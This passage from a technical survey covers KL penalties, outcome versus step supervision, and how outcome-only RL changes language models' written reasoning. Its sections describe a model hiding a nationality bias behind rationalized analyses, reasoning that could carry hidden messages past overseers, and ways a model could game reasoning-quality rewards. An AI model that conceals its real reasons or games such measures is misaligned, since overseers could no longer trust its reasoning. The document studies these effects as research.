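where the log-ratio compares the model's probability for a token with the reference model's. In the loss, the program takes the text before each token as given, so each token answers only for its own log-ratio. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that this gives at best part of the gradient of the whole-response penalty. It omits the effect of a token on what the model writes next. The two placements can agree only when there is a single choice and nothing follows it.

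Suppose the model and the reference each open with A half the time and B half the time. After A, the model writes what the reference would write. After B, it drifts from the reference, and the log-ratios of the later tokens sum to 2 on average. With β = 0.1, a penalty in the reward lowers the average return for opening with B by 0.2 relative to A. A penalty in the loss doesn't affect the choice of opening and only pulls the later tokens back toward the reference. If the drift is strange phrasing, only the penalty in the reward discourages the opening that leads to it.

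Putting the penalty in the reward also discourages second attempts. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a stretch of reasoning typically has 100 to 500 tokens, while the decision to stop or try again takes one. The direct penalty therefore falls almost entirely on the stretch. But if later penalties count towards earlier tokens, the decision to try again is also penalized for the stretch that follows. With β = 0.05 and an average log-ratio of 0.01, another 300 tokens add a penalty of 0.15, so a retry is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 15 percentage points. A reader might therefore see fewer retries. These effects on the text follow from the algebra; the experiments below did not test them, but measured accuracy and stability.

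The effect of a KL penalty also depends on the formula used to estimate it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested two common formulas by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with fresh samples and RLOO's baseline. K1 is −log r and K3 is r − 1 − log r, where r is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. Both have the correct average value, but that doesn't guarantee the correct gradient.

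| Estimate | Placement | Expected gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | reward | correct | stable |
| K1 | loss | zero | often unstable |
| K3 | reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | loss | wrong | stable |

K1 in the loss does nothing on average because its gradient is ∇log π, which averages to zero over the model's own samples. The program still reports a penalty, but it adds only noise. K3 in the loss, GRPO's usual choice, does restrain the model, but it minimizes the divergence with the two models' roles swapped at each token. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) lists a third estimate, half the squared log-ratio, which has the wrong value but the right gradient for a single token.

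Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward gave better accuracy. With β = 0.05, its average relative gain over the other was 6% on math and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. This is good evidence for using K1 in the reward, but it doesn't show how much penalizing tokens for later drift contributes, because the two versions also estimate drift differently.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, even a small penalty can have a large effect. Suppose a group consists of two right answers, with penalties of 0.01 and 0.02. Their rewards are 0.99 and 0.98, which GRPO turns into credits of +1 and −1. The difference in penalties alone determines these credits, and making β ten times smaller would not change them.

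Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, therefore compute the credits from the checker's scores alone, then subtract from each token's credit the penalties for that token and all later ones. In their main test with a large model, this raised the share of math problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts. It also kept the model closer to the reference than a penalty in the loss did. Shah and colleagues didn't have this problem in their main experiments because they used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

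## What a final score can reveal about the steps

Paying people to grade every step of a model's reasoning is expensive, so it matters how much a learner can recover from final scores alone. In theory, final scores work surprisingly well for training a policy that scores well, although much of this benefit disappears for text. They are not enough to determine which steps were sound.

### The coverage theorem

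Suppose a learner has n finished attempts that an old policy made at a task, and can't collect more. Each attempt has H steps, and each step earns a reward, with the rewards adding up to a total between 0 and 1. Under process supervision the learner sees every step's reward, and under outcome supervision it sees only the total. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that a learner can do about as well with totals as with step rewards, up to factors that are polynomial in H (for example, H³ rather than 2ᴴ).

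Their method is a regression. The learner starts with a set of candidate step-reward functions and picks the function r whose totals best match the observed scores R, by minimizing the sum over all attempts of

[r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R]²

The method fits a reward for each step on half of the data, uses the fit to fill in step rewards on the other half, and then runs any algorithm designed for step rewards.

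The fit is accurate for attempts like those of the old policy, but the learner needs it to be accurate for a new policy. How far apart the two can be depends on coverage, which the theory measures in two ways. Trajectory coverage is the largest ratio of new to old probability for any complete attempt. State-action coverage is the largest such ratio for any single state and action, counting all the ways of getting there. A larger number means worse coverage. If the true step rewards are among the candidates, the error in a new policy's estimated average reward is at most about

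H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

where C is the state-action coverage, M is the number of candidates, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

The difference can be enormous. For example, suppose a program walks through 1,000 rooms in a row, with two doors from each room to the next. The old policy picks each door with probability 0.5, and the new one picks them with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. No single choice is more than 1.1 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one, so C is 1.1. But the new policy's most likely route is 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴¹, times as likely as it was under the old policy.

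The proof shows that C is enough, even though a fitted reward could be too high early on and too low later, with the errors canceling in the total. Many routes pass through the same state, and what happens after that state doesn't depend on how the program got there. If the early error varied a lot between routes, the later error couldn't cancel it every time. So when the totals are accurate, the error accumulated before any frequently visited state must be nearly constant across routes. A new policy that mostly visits the same states will then have accurate totals too.

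The basic method needs data that cover every policy the learner might choose well, because errors in the fitted rewards could lead it to choose a policy that the data barely cover. Jia and colleagues also give a version that assumes the worst about whatever the data leave uncertain and needs good coverage only of the best policy.

### Advantages work as step rewards, but Q-values can fail

Trainers often make process rewards by sampling continuations from each step, as Math-Shepherd does, which estimates a Q-value. Jia and colleagues proved that a trainer can replace the true rewards with the advantages of any policy μ, even a bad one, without changing which policy is best. In text generation, this works because the advantages along a response, unlike the Q-values, add up to R − V(x), and V(x) is the same for every response to the prompt.

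The paper's counterexample amounts to a response of two tokens, each 0 or 1, with a reward only at the end. The policy μ always writes 0 and then 1, and it would also write 1 after a first token of 1.

| Response | Final reward | Sum of advantages | Sum of Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 1, 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 |
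| 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |

A model trained to maximize the sum of Q-values would write 1, 0 and lose a third of the available reward. The best response starts with 0, but μ always follows that 0 with a token that earns no reward, so the first token has a Q-value of 0. The second token's advantage makes up for this because, unlike its Q-value, it measures the improvement over what μ would have done.

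The result applies when a trainer adds up Q-values as rewards, not when it uses Q in the policy gradient. The guarantee for advantages weakens when the trainer has to estimate them, since the possible loss grows with H and the square root of coverage.

### When the state is the whole text

The theorem depends on different routes reaching the same state, which never happens in the token-level process because each state contains the whole text so far. The last state and action together make up the entire response, so the largest ratio for a state and action is at least the largest ratio for a whole response. State-action coverage therefore equals trajectory coverage. If the 1,000 doors were 1,000 tokens, C would be about 10⁴¹ instead of 1.1, and the exponential saving would disappear.

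This follows from the definitions and is not one of the paper's theorems. But Jia and colleagues concede the point in their discussion of DPO, where they write that state-action coverage at the token level "essentially reduces to" trajectory coverage.

The theorem still holds for text, but it is much less useful there. Outcome data are still about as good as step data, but both may require an astronomical number of samples. In the standard setup, the two kinds of data barely differ, because the final score is the only nonzero reward. However, the bound describes the worst case, and a learner that generalizes well from one text to similar ones may need far fewer samples.

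A KL penalty can keep the bound useful, because the best policy under it multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(R/β)/Z. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then exp(R/β) is at most e^(1/β) and Z is at least 1. With β = 0.1, no response is more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely under the best policy as under the reference model. This limit does not depend on the response's length, and it also applies to every partial response, because a partial response's ratio is an average over its possible endings. Samples from the reference model therefore cover the best policy reasonably well at any length.

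The same limit also restricts what training can achieve. If the reference model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the best policy with β = 0.1 solves it more than 99% of the time. If the reference model solves it once in a million attempts, the best policy solves it only about 2% of the time. Halving β to 0.05 raises that 2% to 99.8%, but it also raises the bound on the ratio to about 485 million. Runs without a KL penalty, which are now common, have no such bound.

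*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) discusses a related lower bound by Foster and colleagues. In the worst case, for rewards up to 1, finding a nearly optimal policy under a KL penalty takes a number of samples on the order of the coverage or e^(1/β), whichever is smaller. So reinforcement learning is efficient only if the starting model already has a reasonable chance of producing good responses.

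Yuan and Xie propose giving the model a compact state instead of its full history, so that different routes can lead to the same state. They trained Qwen3-4B on three kinds of puzzle, with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, grouped by what the model saw before each move.

| What the model saw | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
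|---|---|---|---|
| First board and all moves so far | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| All boards and moves so far | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |

On the two harder puzzles, most of the gain came from showing the model the current board, and removing the history added another 19 to 31 points. Training on final scores was also part of the problem. When Yuan and Xie instead gave the model the exact advantage of every move, the version that saw only the first board and its own moves reached 54.8% on Futoshiki.

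These models had to output moves without any reasoning text. When Yuan and Xie let the base model reason, it often worked out future boards in writing, which defeated the purpose of the comparison. A reasoning model may therefore write out its own compact state, and may not show the gains in the table.

### Problems where step feedback helps far more

Even when coverage is good, learning from totals alone seems to take more attempts than learning from step rewards. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts are sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, for a learner with only totals to get within ε of the best policy. This result assumes that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so totals can reach H. The best known lower bound with step rewards is H³/ε². A lower bound can't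 prove that the extra factor of H always applies, but Ren and Xie's hard case makes it plausible. The case is a chain with two actions per step and no uncertainty about where they lead, so the difficulty has to come from compressing H rewards into one noisy label.

If the score is not a sum of step rewards, a learner may need exponentially many attempts. Ren and Xie prove that when an attempt scores 1 only if every step succeeds, learning may take on the order of 2ᴴ attempts for H steps, even with a state-action coverage of 2. The problem resembles a combination lock with two options per digit. Random past attempts get each digit right half the time, which gives the coverage of 2, but almost none of them open the lock. With 20 digits, getting the expected loss below 1/8 takes at least 262,000 attempts. If each correct digit earned a reward, a few attempts would reveal the whole combination.

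One could turn this score into a sum by treating the full history as the state and giving a reward only at the last step. The coverage theorem would then apply, but the coverage would be 2ᴴ, so the bound would still be exponential in H. A long proof is somewhat similar, since one bad step can spoil the result. But language models usually start out much better than random guessing, and they can often repair a bad step.

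A learner that collects its own attempts faces similar limits. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs about C_cov × H³/ε² attempts, times a factor for the complexity of the candidate functions. C_cov is the coverage that the best possible dataset would provide. The number of attempts is within a factor of about H of a comparable guarantee with step rewards. The algorithm has to fit rewards and values together, because if it fitted the rewards first and then planned with them, it could keep repeating attempts that never correct its mistake.

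Chen and colleagues also constructed a two-step problem in which outcome feedback does exponentially worse than feedback at each step. The rewards depend on d unknown numbers, and the learner knows in advance where every action leads. About d²/ε² attempts are enough to get within ε of the best policy when the learner sees the reward at each step, but the number grows exponentially in d when it sees only the total, even for ε = 0.1. Learning from the total is as hard as a known bandit problem in which the score is flat almost everywhere and rises only near one hidden direction. The two rewards reveal this direction when seen separately, but the information cancels in their sum. The favorable result doesn't help here because there are too many actions to cover.

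Feedback on segments lies between these extremes. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divided each attempt into m equal segments and compared two kinds of feedback. If the learner sees the sum of the rewards in each segment, more segments hardly help. If it sees only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each segment, they help a great deal. The learner's total shortfall then contains a factor of

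exp(H × r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest reward for a single step. Their lower bound contains nearly the same factor, so no algorithm can avoid it. With 100 steps and r_max = 0.1, the factor is 148 for one segment, 12 for two and 1.6 for ten.

The chance of a thumbs-up follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at high rewards. An attempt with a total reward of 10 gets a thumbs-up 99.995% of the time and one with a total of 9 gets it 99.988% of the time, so the feedback hardly distinguishes them. The same one-point difference is much clearer between a segment with a reward of 1, which gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time, and a segment with a reward of 0, which gets it 50% of the time.

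One binary label per attempt can still be enough to learn from. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) proved this in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* for labels that follow the same kind of curve, with a bound that also gets worse where the curve is flat. The learner there tries to maximize the chance of a positive label, which is closer to training with a checker than maximizing a hidden sum, as Du and colleagues do. The best action may then depend on everything earlier in the attempt, not just the current state. This doesn't complicate learning for text, because the state already contains the history.

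### Many step rewards fit the same scores

Suppose a solution has two steps, setting up an equation and solving it, and receives a final score of 1. Step rewards of (1, 0) credit only the setup and (0, 1) credit only the solving, but both add up to 1, as do (5, −4). If the step rewards in each version add up to the final score for every possible response, all the versions rank the responses in the same order and have the same best policy.

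The general rule, called potential shaping, assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each partial response, with Φ = 0 for the bare prompt and for finished responses. It then adds Φ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward for each step. These additions cancel over a complete response. In the example, setting Φ to −1 after the first step changes the step rewards from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even a learner that knew the exact total for every possible run from a starting state could determine the step rewards only up to this kind of shaping. The rewards for steps that no run can reach could take any value. More data can't remove this ambiguity, because all the remaining possibilities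 give the same totals.

According to Skalse and colleagues, the ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Someone who only wants the best policy can therefore ignore it, but it matters for judging which step was sound, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) give opposite answers.

Many sets of step rewards can add up to the same final score, and the regression of Jia and colleagues returns one of them. Their theorem guarantees that the totals are accurate for new policies, but it doesn't guarantee that each step reward matches what a careful grader would give. Ren and Xie make this distinction precise with a coefficient that compares how much two reward functions differ step by step with how much their outcomes differ. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both candidate step rewards for every response, they differ by 2 across the steps and by 0 in outcome, so the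 coefficient is infinite and the learner can't recover the step rewards. The learner can still find a good policy when the outcome is an ordinary sum of step rewards, because Ren and Xie's guarantee for that case doesn't depend on the coefficient.

Advantages avoid the ambiguity because shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both Q and V, which leaves their difference unchanged. But an advantage depends on the policy that finishes the response. In the running example, opening with real work has an advantage of +0.2 under the current model, but the same opening has an advantage of 0 under a model that always recovers from filler.

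Final scores can still provide indirect evidence about a step. As *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out, when only final scores are available, any test of whether a step was correct has to rely on how outcomes differ between correct and incorrect versions. If the success rate is 0.8 after real work and 0.4 after filler, the expected gap is twice its standard error with ten responses of each kind. If the model usually repairs a certain slip, so that the success rate falls only from 0.80 to 0.78, the same test needs about 3,300 of each. If a false step never affects the answer, final scores can't reveal it, however many responses are compared.

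Locating an error in a long chain is harder still. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that this takes more labeled examples with final answers than with step labels, by a factor that grows like n/ln n for a chain of n steps, provided that no step is redundant. For 20 steps, it measured a factor of 6.7. n/ln n also equals about 6.7 for 20 steps, but the theorem fixes only the rate of growth, so the match may be a coincidence.

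More optimistically, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when a model writes out its thoughts before predicting an outcome, training on outcomes alone can favor thoughts that contain information about which steps were correct. This requires that the outcome is hard to guess from the input, that the model predicts it accurately, and that the correctness of the steps largely determines it. The guarantee weakens if the model can use a shortcut or if a wrong step often leads to a right answer. It is also modest for a yes-or-no outcome, which carries at most one bit of information, whereas identifying one faulty step among 20 equally likely ones takes more than four bits.

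Judgments about parts of a response would remove much more of the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data and people who make mistakes in a specific, predictable way, comparing fragments of any length determines the reward for every possible step. Under the same assumptions, comparing complete runs leaves the shaping ambiguity in place.

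## What outcome-only training does to the written reasoning

Training on final scores changes how a model writes its reasoning, even though the scores don't identify which steps were sound. Outcome rewards tend to make the text clearer and more correct when the model needs it to reach the right answer, but often leave it vague or irrelevant when the model can reach the answer without it.

### Measuring whether the reasoning matters

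*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured two properties of reasoning text before and after training.

Causal importance is how much the model's answer depends on the text. Suppose a model writes T tokens of reasoning and then an answer. The experimenters cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability pₖ that it gives to its original answer. They compare this with p_T, the probability after the full reasoning:

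causal importance = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A score near 0 means the model had settled on its answer almost as soon as it began to write. The score can also be low for text the model did use. For example, if the first tenth of the reasoning settles the answer and the rest checks it, about nine tenths of the terms are close to 0.

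Sufficiency measures whether the reasoning text alone points to one answer. A program deletes the answer from the reasoning, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, tries to recover it twice, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if the two attempts agree and 0 if they don't. Text can pass this test with steps missing, so a low score is more informative than a high one. Using GPT-4.1-mini instead gave nearly the same results.

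Yu and colleagues applied both measures to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and to Llama-3.2-3B. None of these models had been through this kind of training. The researchers chose 40 tasks that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model could sometimes solve. The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checked exercises such as ciphers, small sudokus and matrix manipulation. They trained the models with GRPO on 20,000 examples per task, rewarded only the answer, and allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

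### Higher accuracy, emptier reasoning

In the 3-billion-parameter model, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

Tasks whose reasoning text scored high before training tended to score high afterward, with rank correlations of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency.

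On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out line equations and calculated where the lines met. On matrix manipulation, its accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices. In the most extreme case, Llama's reasoning on futoshiki, a number puzzle, ended up as "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the prompt.

Results varied with the model and the task. The smallest Qwen model ended with low scores on most tasks. In the largest, causal importance was still near 0 on some tasks, but sufficiency generally rose. On the hardest problems in MATH, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose 45 points, from 11% to 56%. Since both measures rose with an accuracy gain of less than 50 points, the 50-point line describes only one model on one set of tasks.

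Yu and colleagues then trained the 3-billion-parameter model again with a prompt that made it answer directly. The direct version was about 5 points more accurate on average on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, but the version that reasoned was 18 points more accurate on tasks where at least one measure had ended high. This comparison is the most convincing part of the study because it doesn't rely on interrupting a model halfway through its reasoning, which rarely happens in training.

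### Two remedies

One remedy is to train the model on good reasoning before reinforcement learning starts. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks where both measures had ended near 0. They had a stronger model, o3-mini, write solutions as if for a student, and trained the 3-billion-parameter model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. Then they ran GRPO as before. The table gives approximate scores after the GRPO run.

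| Example solutions | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy leveled off at about 30% without examples and reached 50–63% with the larger sets of examples. The model could evidently use explicit steps, but it rarely wrote them unprompted, so the reward had few chances to reinforce them.

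The other remedy adds one of the two measures to the reward for a right answer. Rewarding either one generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also scored the text with restatements of the question removed, and the gains remained.

Causal importance also has a loophole. It is an average over all the cut-off points, so a model can raise it by leaving the deciding step until the end. The experiments don't rule this out. Training with either measure is no longer outcome-only, because the reward depends on the reasoning text.

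### Reasoning as a leftover

The blog post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) offers an explanation for text that a model writes but doesn't need. It compares training to evolution, which can leave behind an organ that no longer has a function. On this view, reasoning text is often a record of what accompanied high rewards earlier in training.

The post's main evidence comes from a loan-approval task that Arditi and colleagues used to study hidden biases (*Do models say what they learn?*, 2025). They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to write an analysis of each application and then recommend approval or rejection. The reward favored approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. After training, the recommendations matched this rule 99.5% of the time.

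The model slanted its analysis according to the applicant's nationality but never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, and usually only when summarizing the application. For a 65-year-old Canadian who spent $1,090 a year more than he earned, it called the shortfall a minor concern, but it found a high risk of default for an American with identical finances.

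Arditi then made the trained model skip the analysis and answer immediately. Its recommendations matched the rule 73.6% of the time with the original prompt and 81.3% with a prompt that didn't ask for an analysis. Arditi concludes that the model could do most of the reasoning internally, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

Those figures look less impressive when compared with guessing. About half of the applicants were Canadian, so a coin flip would match the rule 50% of the time. The immediate answers kept 48% of the trained model's advantage over guessing with one prompt and 63% with the other.

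Another test in the original study suggests that the written analysis did affect the model's recommendation. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose analysis didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, and left the analysis unchanged. When the model gave its recommendation again, it made the same one about 85% of the time. The recommendation mostly followed the analysis, even when the application now called for the opposite.

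A commenter on the study proposed that the model decides based on the nationality, writes a justification to match, and then reads the decision back from the justification, so that the analysis works like a cache. In a follow-up, Arditi and colleagues let the model add to the analysis before answering, and 75% of the recommendations stayed the same.

The answer depended on the text, even though the text didn't give the real reason for the decision, so "vestigial" is a poor description of this case. Calling a Canadian's shortfall a minor concern makes approval more likely, so those words have a positive advantage. Citing nationality might have worked just as well, but the model never did so, and training therefore couldn't reinforce it.

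### What the gradient allows

The post argues that training reinforces text that correlates with reward, whether or not the text caused the reward. This is true of a single sample, but not of the average update when the samples are drawn from the current model.

A token with no effect on the answer has an expected credit of zero. Correlation can't change this because the model samples each token at random given the text so far, as in a randomized experiment, so no hidden factor can influence both which token is sampled and the reward.

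Useless text must therefore survive in some other way:

- **Noise.** Useless text can drift at random in finite batches, and Chaudhry's run with coin-flip rewards showed that noise can do real damage.
- **Shared parameters.** The same parameters produce every token. An update that makes a phrase more likely where it helps can also make it more likely where it does nothing.
- **Lapsed usefulness.** Text may help early in training and stop helping later. Its credit then falls to zero, but zero credit doesn't remove it.

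The running example shows how the last of these works. At first, training favors opening with real work (A) over opening with filler (B). Suppose that by the time A's probability reaches 0.9, the model has learned to answer correctly 95% of the time after either opening. Both advantages are now 0, so the model keeps opening with A in nine responses out of ten, even though A no longer makes a correct answer more likely.

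In the loan experiment, a KL penalty and a small formatting reward also helped preserve the written reasoning. The penalty kept the model close to its original way of writing, and the reward encouraged it to put its reasoning between the required markers.

The post also cites results from Arditi and colleagues, who trained models on other rules, such as approving only applicants with a certain education or income. After training, a model tended to use the attribute in its analysis more if doing so had correlated with right answers before training, and less if it had correlated with wrong ones.

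Ordinary cause and effect also explains this, though it looks like reinforcement by correlation. Suppose the rule is to approve only people who spend more than they earn. An untrained model that discusses income will usually go on to reject those people, which is wrong under this rule, so discussing income causes it to score lower. Training can therefore discourage a model from mentioning the attribute that its decisions come to depend on.

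### Would a length penalty remove it?

A commenter on the post doubted that vestigial reasoning would survive if developers penalized length heavily, rewarded only outcomes and tested the model on familiar inputs. The gradient supports this doubt, because with a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a useless 300-token passage has an advantage of −0.03 instead of 0, so training slowly removes it.

The post's author agreed that a length penalty would probably work, but noted that it is technically a form of process supervision. The author also warned that it could teach the model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. The penalty could also leave overseers with nothing to read. In the loan task, it would probably lead the model to write no analysis. Without the penalty, the leftover text at least gives some information, though unreliable, about how the model used to approach the problem.

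People in the same discussion disagreed about which policy leaves more room for hidden messages. A model that has to choose its words carefully might also learn to choose words that avoid suspicion, but a longer text gives it more places to hide a message.

Reasoning may also shrink without an explicit penalty. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) trained models on code, grade-school math and commonsense questions. Their reasoning grew longer as accuracy improved, then shorter once accuracy leveled off. After training, the models did about as well with their reasoning turned off.

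Zero credit would leave the text unchanged, so it can't explain the shortening. One possible cause is GRPO's division by length, which favors short responses when most answers are right, although Singh and colleagues also used other algorithms. Their evidence is fairly weak because they pool results across models and tasks and report few figures.

### When the meaning of the text doesn't matter

It is hard to check whether pages of ordinary prose are valid reasoning, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes. They trained small models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. Before each solution, the training data listed the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every step the models wrote.

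Some models learned from correct search records and others from swapped ones, in which each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. The solutions were correct in both cases. Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with GRPO, rewarding only the solution. In the table, a record counts as valid only if every step in it is valid, and the percentages of valid records cover only mazes that the model solved.

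| Type of maze | Search records in training | Mazes solved, before → after GRPO (%) | Valid records, before → after GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | correct | 79.9 → 89.6 | 97.1 → 98.2 |
| Without loops | swapped | 83.3 → 99.5 | 0 → 0 |
| With loops | correct | 56.2 → 89.1 | 81.1 → 43.4 |
| With loops | swapped | 89.1 → 98.5 | 0 → 0 |

Models trained on irrelevant records did better than models trained on correct ones. They also did far better than a model trained on solutions alone, which solved 10% of the mazes without loops. The extra tokens clearly helped, but not because of their meaning as search steps. As the share of swapped records increased, accuracy first fell and then recovered. Valmeekam and colleagues take this as a sign that consistency matters more than correctness.

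GRPO raised validity slightly on mazes without loops, but on mazes with loops it cut validity by almost half while raising accuracy by 33 points. The validity measure is strict, though, so a small rise in the error rate per step can produce a fall this large. If a record has 500 steps that fail independently, a rise from 0.04% to 0.17% is enough.

The length of the records was also an unreliable guide to effort. On mazes like those in training, the model wrote longer records when A* needed longer searches, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On unfamiliar mazes, the correlation was 0.02.

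These results show that outcome rewards can improve answers without improving the validity of the text before them. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in large models, which start out having learned much more about how written arguments work. The swapped models had also learned their irrelevant text by imitation rather than from GRPO, though GRPO didn't remove it.

### Illegible reasoning

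Without a KL penalty, outcome-only training doesn't correct a model's wording if it drifts from ordinary language in ways that don't affect the answer. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. OpenAI's older model o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a 2025 paper, seemed to show that the problem was widespread. In one experiment, DeepSeek's R1, the successor to R1-Zero, worked through 100 difficult science questions, and GPT-4o graded its reasoning for illegibility. Much of the reasoning was gibberish.

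*R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a research note by nostalgebraist, repeated that experiment with the same code but with a different company running the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. The share of responses scoring 7 or more fell from 20% to zero, and the share of correct answers rose from 37% to 41%. On the questions with the least legible reasoning in the original data, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%.

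The gibberish therefore probably came from a badly configured server, not from R1's training. The original paper's author accepted this and said the paper doesn't support some of its claims, but still thinks its other results suggest that models get some use out of illegible text. That could be true even if legible reasoning would have worked better.

That leaves o3 and R1-Zero as the main examples of drift. In the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, researchers disagree about how typical these models are. Some expect word meanings to drift under outcome rewards unless developers intervene, and suspect that companies with legible models apply training pressure to the reasoning text. Others reply that models from many companies, including some more capable than o3, reason in much more ordinary English, and that a good starting point may be enough to keep their reasoning that way.

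One commenter also reports that o3's endless repetitions appeared mostly during later safety training, and that its earlier reasoning used words with new meanings but had fewer loops. Zero credit allows wording to drift without causing it to, so the gradient is compatible with both sides of this debate.

### Evidence that outcome rewards favor correct reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make the case for outcome rewards. Let p be the probability that the model's reasoning is correct and complete. Let α be the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, and β the chance after flawed reasoning. With a large group of samples, the average GRPO credit is

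- (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for responses with correct reasoning
- −p(α − β)/σ for responses with flawed reasoning

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is larger than β, training favors correct reasoning on average, although the checker never looks at it. The running example is a special case. With p = 0.5, α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, the credits are +0.41 and −0.41, which are the familiar +0.2 and −0.2 divided by σ.

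The theorem assumes that α is larger than β. Wen and colleagues concede that this assumption can fail when a model has a bias that happens to produce right answers, and that training could then reinforce flawed reasoning.

They expect β, the probability that flawed reasoning leads to a right answer, to fall during training, which would strengthen the push toward correct reasoning. But a right answer earns the same credit whatever the reasoning, so training can also raise β and weaken that push.

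With hundreds of attempts at each problem, a model often solves as many problems before this training as after it. Some researchers concluded that training only makes the model find solutions faster. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the successes before training were lucky, so they counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model grade the reasoning several times, and they checked some of its hardest cases by hand.

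By this standard, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B beat the original model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better test because they came out after the original model's training data ended. The difference was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on a set with many physics problems.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training themselves. Among responses with right answers, the share with correct reasoning rose from the first steps and kept rising, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered nearly all of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial share of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

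This is good evidence that outcome rewards can improve reasoning on hard math problems. The main weakness is that the grader might give higher scores to text that resembles its own. Singh and colleagues instead found that correct reasoning became less common as accuracy rose. But their tasks were easier and many were multiple-choice, so models could more often answer correctly without sound reasoning.

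### When to expect each pattern

Wen and colleagues' formula helps to explain why these studies disagree. Leaving out the division by σ, the push toward correct reasoning is proportional to

p(1 − p)(α − β)

On hard competition problems, α − β is large because a model can rarely guess the answer or work it out without writing down its reasoning. Outcome rewards should improve the reasoning there, as they did in the AIME experiments and on the hardest MATH problems. On a task that the model can learn to do internally, α − β is small from the start or shrinks during training. Outcome rewards then put little or no pressure on the reasoning, which is consistent with the results on the ReasoningGym tasks where direct answers worked just as well.

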